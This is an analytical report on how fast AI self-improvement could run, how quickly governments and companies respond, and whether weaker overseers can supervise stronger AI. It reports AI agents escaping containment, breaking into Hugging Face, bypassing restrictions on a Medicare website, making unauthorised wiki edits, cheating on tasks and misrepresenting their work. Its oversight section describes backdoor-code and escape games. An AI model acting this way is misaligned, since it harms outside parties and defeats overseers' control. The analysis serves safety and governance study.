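Language models have learned mostly from text on the internet. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that after 2028 the supply of this text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, developers have partly solved this problem by letting models attempt tasks, checking the answers automatically and training on the results. AI research suits this approach because an agent can test whether a change makes training faster. Biology suits it less well because experiments on living things give slower and noisier results.

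A shortage of data might therefore make an explosion narrower without preventing it. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. Only the narrow abilities have to improve for the feedback loop to accelerate. Governments might then face dramatic advances in mathematics, software and perhaps chemistry while AI remained mediocre at messier work.

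Some research tasks may also continue to need people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that cannot easily replace one another. More efficient software lets a company run more copies of its AI, but extra copies don't help with tasks that none of them can do. More capable software reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. If people still do a tenth of the work, research can run at most ten times as fast, as Thorstad's bottleneck argument implies. If AI improves until people do only a twentieth, the limit rises to twenty times. The paper shows how better AI could get past human bottlenecks, but it leaves out possible shortages of computing power.

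Partial automation could also produce only a short burst of progress. Suppose half the cost of building a model comes from a process that AI can improve and half from one that it cannot. Making the first process a thousand times cheaper cuts the total cost by only about half. Some processes are also close to their limits. If code already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency, neither a human nor an AI can more than double its speed on that chip.

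Training a frontier model often takes three months or more. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* says this would slow an intelligence explosion but finds plausible ways around it. Developers can keep improving a model after its initial training, and more efficient methods shorten the next run. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence of how much these workarounds could help.

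### Ord's theorem about generation time

Ord argues that the length of each round of improvement, which he calls the generation time, matters more than it does in most models. The equations above treat improvement as continuous, so a tiny software gain immediately speeds up the search for the next one. In practice, researchers have to train or modify a system before they can use it.

His theorem says that capability can grow without bound before a fixed date only if two conditions hold:

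1. The generation times add up to a finite total, even over infinitely many generations.
2. The gains in capability add up to more than any finite amount.

Generation times that keep halving, as in Chalmers's speed explosion, meet the first condition. Generation times that shrink towards zero more slowly may not. For example, times of 1 year, ½ year, ⅓ year, ¼ year and so on approach zero, but their sum grows without limit, so only finitely many generations fit before any date.

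In the theorem, the size of each generation's improvement matters surprisingly little. If generation times shrink as slowly as 1, ½, ⅓, ¼, no finite gain per generation, however large, leads to a mathematical singularity. If they shrink slightly faster, even small and diminishing gains can lead to one, as long as the gains add up without limit.

A fixed minimum generation time rules out a mathematical singularity. If each generation takes at least a month, at most twelve fit into a year, and each adds only a finite amount. Growth can still be faster than exponential. Suppose a system starts at a capability of 2 and each monthly generation squares the capability of the one before. Capability would go from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, then pass four billion after five months. The doubling time would shrink towards zero even though every generation still took a month, which is why Ord warns against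 confusing doubling time with generation time.

Ord thinks some minimum is likely. An AI system can redesign the software around itself in seconds, but such changes soon stop producing gains if the model stays the same. Improving the initial training takes months, and developing a new way of making chips might take decades. He considers it plausible that progress would first accelerate as machines replaced people in AI research, then settle into a much faster exponential, and finally level off. Even a steady tenfold speed-up would fit ten years of progress into one.

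### What a compulsory wait would change

The theorem has a consequence for Amodei's proposed waiting period, though Ord does not draw it. If the law requires a company to wait before a new model helps build the next, the wait sets a minimum generation time. A rule that covered every route by which AI improves its successors would therefore rule out a mathematical singularity, but not growth faster than exponential.

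The effect of a 90-day rule on the worked example depends on how many model generations each doubling of software quality takes. Suppose each doubling requires one new model, and the rule prevents any doubling from taking less than 90 days.

| Doubling | Duration without the rule | Duration with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| First | 137 days | 137 days |
| Second | 104 days | 104 days |
| Third | 80 days | 90 days |
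| Sixth | 35 days | 90 days |
| Ninth | 16 days | 90 days |
| All nine | About 17 months | About 29 months |

Ninety days is about two-thirds as long as the first doubling takes, but nearly six times as long as the ninth. The rule would therefore slow a company only a little at first and most when progress was fastest. Software would improve at most about one and a half times as fast as it does today, whereas without the rule it would reach ten times today's pace.

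Companies might respond by making each generation a bigger improvement. If every new model were four times as good as the last instead of twice as good, progress would run at about three times today's pace under the same rule. A legislature trying to limit the speed of progress would need to monitor how much each generation improves as well as the time between generations. Ord suggests requiring companies to report their generation times, which would show, before a wait was needed, whether those times were getting shorter.

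### How much AI is speeding up research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's software in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer there added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

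Anthropic also tests whether its models can make a small training program run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. This is strong evidence that AI can optimise a clearly defined process, but people set both the goal and the measure of success.

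Anthropic has less evidence about research judgement. It collected 129 moments at which researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The improvement between models is more informative than either score. Anthropic chose moments where people had done badly, so a score above 50% does not mean that Claude has better judgement than its researchers.

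Later figures show people delegating larger pieces of work to AI. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that the share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. The remaining work probably includes many of the hardest decisions.

None of these figures directly measures how much faster AI is improving. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Such answers are unreliable. When METR (2026) reviewed another Anthropic staff survey, it found that the results provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the small sample and how the questions were framed. Controlled experiments can also be unreliable. In February, METR (2026) found that many developers no longer wanted to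 take part in a study that would make them work without AI. Those who benefit most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, so the study would underestimate the benefit.

Faster researchers also do not speed up progress by the same factor, because they still have to wait for experiments. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double the overall pace of AI progress. Anthropic had estimated that doubling it would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed. Depending on which estimate is right, the same survey result could mean that a company is close to doubling its pace of progress or far from it.

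Tests of the models show more clearly what they can do, though not how much they help. According to Chan and colleagues, METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, has doubled about every three months since 2024, compared with about every seven months before. Anthropic reports that in early 2025 Claude Sonnet 3.7 could manage tasks that take people about an hour and a half. About a year later, METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could manage tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what its tests could measure. Ord cautions that even an infinite time horizon would only mean perfect reliability on tasks like those in the test. A model with one could still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

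Progress has also sped up on other measures. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index, which combines many tests, rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration in three of four measures, mostly in programming and mathematics. The fourth, which gives models no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code, showed no acceleration. The change in 2024 roughly coincided with a new approach to training, so it is not necessarily a sign that AI was improving itself.

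AI still has clear weaknesses as a researcher. Anthropic says that Claude falls well short of people at choosing which goals to pursue. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. They add that current systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work.

In a more encouraging test of automated research, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, how to get a weak model to supervise a stronger one reliably. Anthropic reports that two people closed about 23% of the gap between poor and ideal supervision in a week, while a team of agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had written the scoring system, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. The result is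 good evidence that agents can improve a score, but weaker evidence that they can find ideas that work more widely.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues combine several of these measurements to estimate whether AI progress could already accelerate without more people or chips. They multiply three numbers: how much software improves when research effort rises, how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, and how much more capable AI becomes when software improves. If the product is above 1, each round of improvement is larger than the last.

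They put the first number at about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with Epoch AI's index, on which doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must roughly double research effort, which is an increase of about 15% per point.

The best available estimate is that each point makes staff about 9% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when researchers had no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. If those 16 points made staff four times as productive, each point added about 9%, since 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. At 15% a point, staff would have become about nine times as productive.

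Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough, although it seems to be strengthening. Their estimate of 9% is probably too high, because it relies on the survey figure. But it also averages over more than a year, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. A company probably wouldn't divert so many chips from experiments unless it found the help valuable.

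Crossing the threshold would not prove that an explosion had begun. Ord points out that growth over a limited range does not show how growth will continue, because the loop may weaken later. An explosion could also follow a period in which the loop looked weak. A government using this threshold as a warning sign would have to check both whether the product had passed 1 and whether it was rising.

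### How far forecasts differ

According to Whitfill and Wu, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario *AI 2027* projects superintelligence through recursive self-improvement by 2027, and the influential essay *Situational Awareness* projects it by the end of the decade. In 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected to have an automated AI researcher by 2028, and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, thought one was a few years away. Chan and colleagues cite an extrapolation in which AI completes months-long research projects by mid-2028, but it depends on the recent trend in METR's time horizons continuing.

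In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028, according to Cunningham and colleagues. They also report a smaller forecasting study from August 2025, in which METR asked whether the growth rate of effective computing power would triple by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record of predictions, gave it 8%. The METR forecasts predate the 2026 measurements, so the forecasters might answer differently now.

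How quickly automated research could keep improving AI on a fixed stock of chips is probably the most important unknown, according to *Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process*. Nobody can yet measure this speed, which would eventually fall as AI approached the limits of what those chips could do. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, researchers who have criticised Yudkowsky and Soares's book, disagree with the AI Futures Project most about this speed. Measurements of how much code AI writes cannot settle the question, but the randomised experiments that Ho and Whitfill propose, in which research teams would get different budgets of computing power, would test at least part of it.

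## How quickly governments and companies can act

As AI progress accelerates, a slow response falls further behind. In the worked example of accelerating software progress, an institution that needs two months to act would miss less than half a doubling near the start and almost four doublings near the end. Responses to AI and other fast-moving dangers have taken from a few seconds to five years, and much of the difference depends on whether people had to make a new rule or could use an existing one.

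| Response | What people relied on | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| The EU gains power to enforce rules on general-purpose AI, after first proposing an AI law | A new law | 5 years 3 months |
| OpenAI tells Australian authorities about the Medicare breach | No formal policy on public reporting | About 3 months |
| The US government lifts its order against two Anthropic models | Case-by-case negotiation | 18 days |
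| OpenAI traces the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents | Security monitoring | About 10 days |
| The UK Parliament passes the Coronavirus Act | A new emergency law | 6 days |
| Anthropic disables the two models after the US order | Existing export-control powers | Under 7 hours |
| OpenAI stops a training run that has reached the internet | Staff, after an automatic stop failed | Under 3 hours |
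| OpenAI halts a job's output once someone decides to | A halt system built in advance | 35 seconds or less |
| A futures exchange pauses trading during a crash | An automatic rule | Almost at once |

### The EU's five years

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021 but could not enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, until 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and the member governments took about 32 months to reach a political agreement. Formal votes and publication took another eight months, and the law then gave companies and regulators two years to prepare before the Commission could enforce these rules.

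The original proposal for the EU's AI Act regulated AI mainly according to its intended use and had no specific rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months later, so legislators had to work out such rules during the negotiations. The final law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Legislators did adapt to a large, unexpected development, but a take-off could bring several more before they had time to respond to the first.

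More than a third of the five years was a preparation period that legislators chose to include. They could shorten it in an emergency, but a regulator that gained its powers overnight might not have staff qualified to use them. The Commission can update the Act's compute threshold more quickly, unless Parliament or the member governments object within three months, a period they can extend to six. This takes much less than five years, but it only works for changes that legislators anticipated.

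### A pandemic that grew faster than the response

Legislators can act much faster when they are frightened. The British government introduced its Coronavirus Act on 19 March 2020, and it became law six days later. But ministers used a public health law from 1984 to order people to stay at home, so they had the main legal power they needed before the virus reached Britain.

The World Health Organization declared Covid-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020, and the British prime minister announced a lockdown 53 days later. Part of the problem was that the government's scientific advisers underestimated how fast the epidemic was growing. In mid-March they thought cases were doubling every five or six days, when the true figure was probably three or four. Over a week, cases multiply by about 2.4 if they double every five and a half days, and by four if they double every three and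 a half.

In 2025, Britain's public inquiry into the pandemic cited modelling which suggested that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England during the first wave, or 48% of the total. Other countries' experience varied. Epidemiologists had well-tested equations and could watch the virus spread through Italy first, advantages that officials facing an AI take-off would lack.

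A government can have the power it needs and still use it too late, because exponential growth looks mild until shortly before it becomes overwhelming. It may also refuse to act for reasons that faster procedures would not change. In September 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, rejected a pause in AI development, arguing that China would not pause, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

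### An evening to switch off, 18 days to switch back on

The US government has shown that it can act against an AI company within hours. Anthropic launched Fable 5 for general use on 9 June 2026. The model had the same underlying abilities as the more restricted Mythos 5, but added safeguards meant to keep ordinary users from using its strongest hacking skills. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21pm Eastern Time on 12 June to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic.

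The order came from the Commerce Department, a US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). It relied on export controls, which can apply within the United States because American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export. Anthropic said it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone. Kahn (*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026) reported that it had done so before midnight.

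The evidence was a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Amazon had reportedly described it in a report to the administration, according to the risk consultancy RANE (2026). Anthropic complained that the government's letter contained no details and that officials had presented their evidence only verbally. After reviewing what it believed to be Amazon's report, the company said the jailbreak was narrow and that other public models could do the same things without being jailbroken. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. But if officials did act on a single report that the company had no chance to answer, they moved faster by skipping the checks that would have shown whether they were right.

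Undoing the order took much longer. On 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos to a limited group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. A few days earlier, Fortune (2026) had reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had needed to do to satisfy the government, and a source said that the two sides were still working on a framework for future cases. According to CIO Dive, Anthropic also objected that the industry had no agreed standard for judging how serious a jailbreak was.

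*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers, because officials thought the model's capabilities resembled those that had prompted the action against Anthropic. The article does not name the officials or the legal power they used, so the case is better evidence of how much they could obtain than of how fast they moved.

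Neither case shows that the government could have slowed a take-off. The order against Anthropic restricted who could use the models, and as the company described it, American employees could still have used them to develop newer ones. At most, losing its foreign researchers' help might have slowed Anthropic down.

The speed of the order also made it easy to suspect abuse. The administration had already fallen out with Anthropic over military uses of its models, and Kahn reports that some observers saw the order as further punishment. The well-defined process that Amodei wants for blocking models might take days instead of hours. That delay could be dangerous if a model is already in public use, but it would usually do little harm if the model is still in testing.

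### OpenAI stops its own training

A company can stop its own work without legislation, and OpenAI did so twice in the late summer of 2026. The first time, it was partly following a rule it had written 16 months earlier, in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*. The rule requires extra safeguards during development if a model reaches a "Critical" level of capability, whether or not the company intends to release the model. In cybersecurity, a model reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

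On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached this level. It slowed development and stopped internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company acted before it had proof, which matters because a rule that applies only once a dangerous ability is certain would usually apply too late.

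According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, the company had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident in July, it had also stopped research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools with access to the internet, then let them resume one by one as each met new security standards.

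These costs were real, but they did not last long. OpenAI released Astra in early September, less than four weeks after announcing that it might have critical capabilities.

The second pause followed an escape on 20 September, when a research model in a restricted training environment gained limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The system should then have shut the run down automatically but did not, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

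OpenAI had said in August that staff should pause any activity that its monitoring flagged as a likely breach of a critical security boundary, unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If the September alert was for such a breach, the run continued for about five times as long as the rule allowed. The rule was a month old, and staff may have been relying on the automatic shutdown.

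OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It said it would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). On 28 September, it also delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised concerns. The same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for the evidence developers should assemble before continuing a frontier training run. The company had written this guidance within eight days of the escape, though it was still working on the full framework. No outside body had to agree that the safeguards were good enough for training to resume.

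### What 35 seconds measures

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's revised safeguards for every stage from training to release, including a central system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* says that a model's output stops within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It says output also stops if the halt system itself fails, which protects against the emergency stop being broken when someone needs it.

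The system acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it does not depend on researchers writing stop functions into their own programs. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, explains that the delay can reach 35 seconds because the infrastructure briefly stores each job's permission to run before checking it again. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

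Removing those last seconds would make little difference, because they are counted only from when somebody decides to stop the job. In September, up to 168 minutes passed between the escape and the manual stop. If the new system had existed and staff had used it as soon as they acknowledged the alert, the total would have been under 19 minutes, nearly all of it spent detecting the problem. If they had taken the full half hour to rule out a false alarm, the total would have been about 46 minutes.

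### Days to notice and months to tell

The escape in September was quick to detect compared with what had happened earlier in the year. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the following dates:

- **Late May:** one OpenAI team notices agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission.
- **5 July:** OpenAI opens a security incident after an internal service fails. It makes repairs, and testing resumes.
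- **About 10 July:** agents begin breaking into Hugging Face.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face tells the public about the intrusion.
- **19 July:** OpenAI's security monitoring raises an alert about suspicious activity on its own systems.
- **20 July:** OpenAI connects that activity with the intrusion.
- **21 July:** OpenAI tells the public that its models were responsible.

The public learned of the intrusion about six days after it began, and of its cause five days later. Hugging Face had meanwhile detected and contained the attack on its own and reported it to law enforcement, according to Nolan. For several days, Hugging Face knew about the attack but not who was behind it, and the company running the agents did not know they were attacking anyone.

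More sensitive monitoring would have helped, but OpenAI already had an important clue in late May. The people who led the response on 5 July did not know about the agents' improvised communications or understand why they mattered. They repaired the damage they could see and let the tests continue. An organisation can fail to act on a warning just because one team saw it and a different team could have used it.

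The Australian case took longer to come out. In June, an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on a government website for Medicare statistics, but the authorities heard about it only in September, according to TechSpot. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. TechSpot does not say when OpenAI discovered the breach, so the three-month delay could be due to slow detection, slow reporting or both. A legal deadline for reporting would fix only slow reporting.

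A third case suggests that reporting was at least part of the problem. Agents began making unauthorised edits to a public wiki on 24 May, and visits from OpenAI's network first appeared there on 21 June, according to SiliconANGLE. The edits stopped the next day. OpenAI later explained that it had historically treated misaligned behaviour as a research question to describe in scientific publications, not as a security incident. That approach gave staff no particular reason to notify the wiki's owner.

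In September, OpenAI still had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. Dean Ball, by then the company's head of strategic futures, told Axios that other companies had none either. An Illinois bill would require developers to report critical safety failures within 72 hours, according to CPO Magazine. If the 72 hours start when a company discovers the failure, the rule could cut the reporting delay from months to days in a case like the wiki edits, but a company that never looks for failures would have nothing to report.

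### Rules that act by themselves

For decades, stock exchanges have used rules that take effect at machine speed. On 19 October 1987, the main American share index fell by almost 23% in a day. A year later, regulators approved circuit breakers, which automatically halt trading after a fall of a set size. Under the current version, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index normally stops trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall stops it for another 15, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. On 9 March 2020, the index fell by 7% within five minutes of opening, and trading stopped without any official having to decide.

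A trigger can also fail to activate in a dangerous situation. On 6 May 2010, automated trading contributed to a crash in which share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Prices did not fall far enough to trigger the market-wide circuit breakers. A separate automatic rule paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, after which its price began to recover. Regulators approved circuit breakers for individual shares five weeks later.

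An automatic trigger can make matters worse. In January 2016, China's new circuit breaker closed the stock market twice in its first four trading days, probably in part because investors hurried to sell before it could stop them. Regulators suspended the rule after the second closure. AI developers might react similarly to a limit on capabilities, by rushing to finish a training run before they reached it.

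OpenAI now has something similar to a stock exchange's circuit breaker for one kind of event. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the system alerts security staff and automatically stops the job, according to 日本時事新聞. An automatic rule suits this case because a model in a sealed environment should never reach the internet, so nobody has to judge how much access is too much. A dangerous jump in capability would be much harder to use as a trigger. Evaluators need time to test a model and may disagree about the results, whereas an exchange knows the price of a share at every moment. A sufficiently capable AI system might also tamper with the mechanism meant to stop it, a risk that exchanges don't face from a falling share price.

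### Using a rule and making one

The cases mostly support Chan and colleagues' call for governments to prepare measures in advance. The responses that took hours or less all used existing powers or systems. New rules took between several days and several years, and the quickest came from a single company, a financial regulator and a parliament during a national emergency. None of these bodies had to settle a dispute between rival countries, which an international limit on AI would require.

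A rule that is ready in advance must also suit the problem. Export controls gave the US government a fast way to act against Anthropic, but they were designed to keep technology from foreigners, not to make AI safe. As a result, an order about nationality ended up disconnecting American customers. A power designed for a take-off could stop the research that was accelerating it and leave other uses of the same model alone.

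A pause also needs a rule for when it ends. A circuit breaker specifies when trading resumes, so a false alarm stops trading for 15 minutes. Anthropic had to negotiate for 18 days, and OpenAI decided for itself when its own training was safe to resume. Without clear conditions, a government would face pressure to end an expensive pause early, or could prolong one for political reasons. Officials might also hesitate to start a pause if they did not know how to end it.

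If governments prepared properly, speed alone would not prevent them from acting during a take-off lasting months. They could decide in advance which events should stop automated research, and require companies to build the means of stopping it. A take-off lasting days would leave time for almost nothing except rules that take effect automatically. In either case, the preparations would work only for dangers that somebody had anticipated and could detect.

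### What war games can add

No AI take-off has happened, so several groups have simulated one. Chan and colleagues point to exercises by Intelligence Rising, the AI Futures Project and the research organisation RAND.

In the game Intelligence Rising, players run governments and AI companies over several simulated years. In 2024, its facilitators summarised their observations from 43 games held over four years. Races between players tended to destabilise the simulated world, and good outcomes usually depended on cooperation between rivals. Players reached international agreements but often struggled to maintain them. Cybersecurity mattered repeatedly, because a lead in AI was of little use to a player who could not protect it from theft. Unexpected crises could also change the course of a game.

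The AI Futures Project drew on about 25 tabletop exercises when it wrote its scenario *AI 2027*. Participants play political leaders, company executives and the AI systems, which lets them explore what happens when hurried leaders rely on an adviser with its own aims. But the organisers expect a fast take-off and build one into the game, so a frantic ending is not independent evidence that a real take-off would be frantic.

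In RAND's *Robot Insurgency* exercise, participants acted as senior US national security officials during a wave of cyberattacks by AI agents that nobody controlled. Their response depended heavily on who they thought was responsible. The Hugging Face incident suggests that this could be hard to establish in a real attack, since OpenAI took about ten days to recognise that its own agents were responsible. In a more serious attack, a government might spend those ten days suspecting a foreign power, and might retaliate.

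War games cannot measure how long a real government would take to act. The facilitators decide how fast AI improves and what information players receive. Most players do not hold the offices they represent, and their bad decisions have no real political or financial consequences. Compressing several years into an afternoon also rushes their decisions. The games are better at exposing gaps in preparation, such as a missing phone number or a decision that nobody has the authority to make. Governments could learn more about their own speed by sending serving officials an unannounced simulated alert and timing how long they take to agree on a response.

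## Whether people can oversee systems more capable than themselves

A rule that takes effect in seconds is useless if nobody can tell when a system has broken it. The claim that governance stops at human level assumes that people cannot tell when the system is far more capable than they are. But people often judge work they could not have done. A homeowner who knows nothing about plumbing can see whether the tap still drips, but might not learn for years that the plumber cracked a pipe inside the wall. Similarly, people can judge some of the work they want from AI by looking at the result, but other work could have flaws they would not notice.

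### Checking can be easier than producing

Finding the prime factors of 1,022,117 by trying each prime number in turn takes 169 attempts. Someone who is given the answer, 1,009 × 1,013, can confirm it with one multiplication, regardless of how capable or honest its source is.

Mathematical proofs written in a formal language have the same property. A proof checker, such as the program Lean, tests whether every line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. *The Mathocalypse* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, reports that OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026, with a version for Lean. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, no fast algorithm can do even slightly better than the standard approximate methods, unless a huge class of apparently intractable problems is easy after all. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the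 conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. Lean can certify a proof that human experts had failed to find, without any understanding of the subject.

Software can also check work more strictly than people do. Mathematicians had long accepted a proof of about 15,000 pages that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of a large part of algebra. In 2026, the company Axiom Math had dozens of AI agents translate the proof into a form that a computer can check. The company reports in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that this work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

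The checker verifies a proof only of the statement as typed. Lean's main library, for example, treats any number divided by zero as zero. Someone who asked for a number whose reciprocal is zero would get a valid answer, zero, to a question that has no answer in ordinary mathematics. People therefore still have to read the statement, even if they never read the proof. This is manageable for the Unique Games Conjecture, which mathematicians stated precisely in 2002.

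Few of the things governments want from AI have a precise formal statement. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) treats this as a problem in its own right. People might agree on what they want from intelligent machines and still be unable to say it precisely enough for a machine to interpret it faithfully. A limit of 10²⁴ operations on a training run is precise, but a rule against helping anyone to undermine democracy would probably lose much of its intended meaning if it were made precise enough for a proof checker.

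Checking can also be harder than producing. Unlike someone checking the factors of a number, a safety inspector often has to show that something doesn't exist, such as a hidden flaw in a program. The inspector has to rule out every place the flaw could be, while whoever planted it needed only one.

### Four games between a weak overseer and a strong opponent

Nobody can test oversight on a superintelligence, so researchers set weaker AI models to supervise stronger ones. Methods meant to make this work are called scalable oversight. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measures how the supervisor's success depends on the capability gap. In its experiments, language models play games in which one model, the Guard, tries to stop another, the Houdini, from evading oversight.

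They rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess. If the Houdini's rating in a game is higher than the Guard's by some gap, then

Guard's chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(gap ÷ 400))

Equally rated players each win half the time, and a Guard who is 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time. Each model also had a general rating, from a website where people compare chatbots' answers. Engels and colleagues assumed that skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play at all, then rises in a straight line with general ability, and goes flat again once the model has mastered the game. For example, two superintelligent players of noughts and crosses would always draw. A 400-point lead in general rating can therefore mean a much larger lead in one game and no lead in another.

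| Game | The overseer's task | Who gained more from greater general ability | Oversight success at a general gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers work out which player is secretly killing them | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two arguing models is right | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An inspector spots malicious behaviour hidden in a program | System under oversight | 10.0% |
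| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | Overseer | 9.4% |

Debate looks by far the best of the four games, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. A player acting at random would almost never win the other three games. All four results are poor, and Engels and colleagues found that they get worse as the overseen system gets stronger.

The games differ more in how ability affects them. In Debate, better debaters were no more successful at misleading the judge, probably because each had an equally good opponent, but more capable judges performed better. In Wargames, stronger models escaped about as often as weaker ones, so the monitor's low success rate mostly reflects how hard the game was for a weak monitor, whichever model it faced. Backdoor Code is the most worrying for anyone who wants AI to write software, because the attacker's skill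 rose faster than the inspector's. Stronger attackers did better only because they were more likely to write a flawed program that still worked; they did not hide the flaws any better.

These percentages are not estimates of how often oversight would fail in a real company. The malicious code was simple enough that a person could often have spotted it. In Wargames, a third model narrated the story and decided who had won, so the game tested whether models could tell a convincing story about an escape. The researchers also told the models to be deceptive, and deception that arises in training may differ. No human overseers took part.

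### Chains of overseers

If a gap of 400 points is too wide, people might bridge it in steps, using a trusted model to oversee a slightly stronger one, then trusting that one to oversee the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain works is the product of the chances at each step.

Whether this helps depends on which side the game favours when the players are equally able. Suppose the overseer has a head start worth 600 points, general ability helps both sides equally, and the final system is 1,200 points above the first overseer. Overseeing it directly would succeed about 3% of the time. Three steps of 400 points would each succeed 76% of the time, and all three would succeed 44% of the time. Seven steps raise the total to about 57%. By ten steps the total has started to decline, because each extra step is another chance to fail.

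A chain is worse than a single step if the overseer has no head start and ability helps both sides equally. If equally able players each win half the time, an overseer 400 points behind has a 9% chance of success in one step and a 6% chance in two. A chain can still help if overseers gain more from general ability than the systems they oversee, as they did in Mafia, Debate and Wargames, because the overseers further up the chain then have the advantage. Researchers building such chains therefore need tasks that favour the overseer from the outset, or come to do so as both sides become more capable. These calculations assume that every model that passes is fully trustworthy and that the steps are independent. Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned system could "poison" the development of its successors, in which case one failure would make later ones more likely.

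Engels and colleagues add a formula for how long control would last if oversight had to succeed repeatedly. If each new generation of AI carried a 5% risk of a permanent loss of control, people would more likely than not have lost control after 14 generations. That would take three and a half years if each generation lasted three months, but only about six and a half months if a take-off shortened each generation to two weeks. A compulsory wait between generations would lengthen that time.

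### Learning from a weaker teacher

An older line of experiments tests whether a strong model can learn the right behaviour from a teacher that is often wrong. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as the much older GPT-2. If GPT-4 only imitated its teacher, it would learn the teacher's mistakes too.

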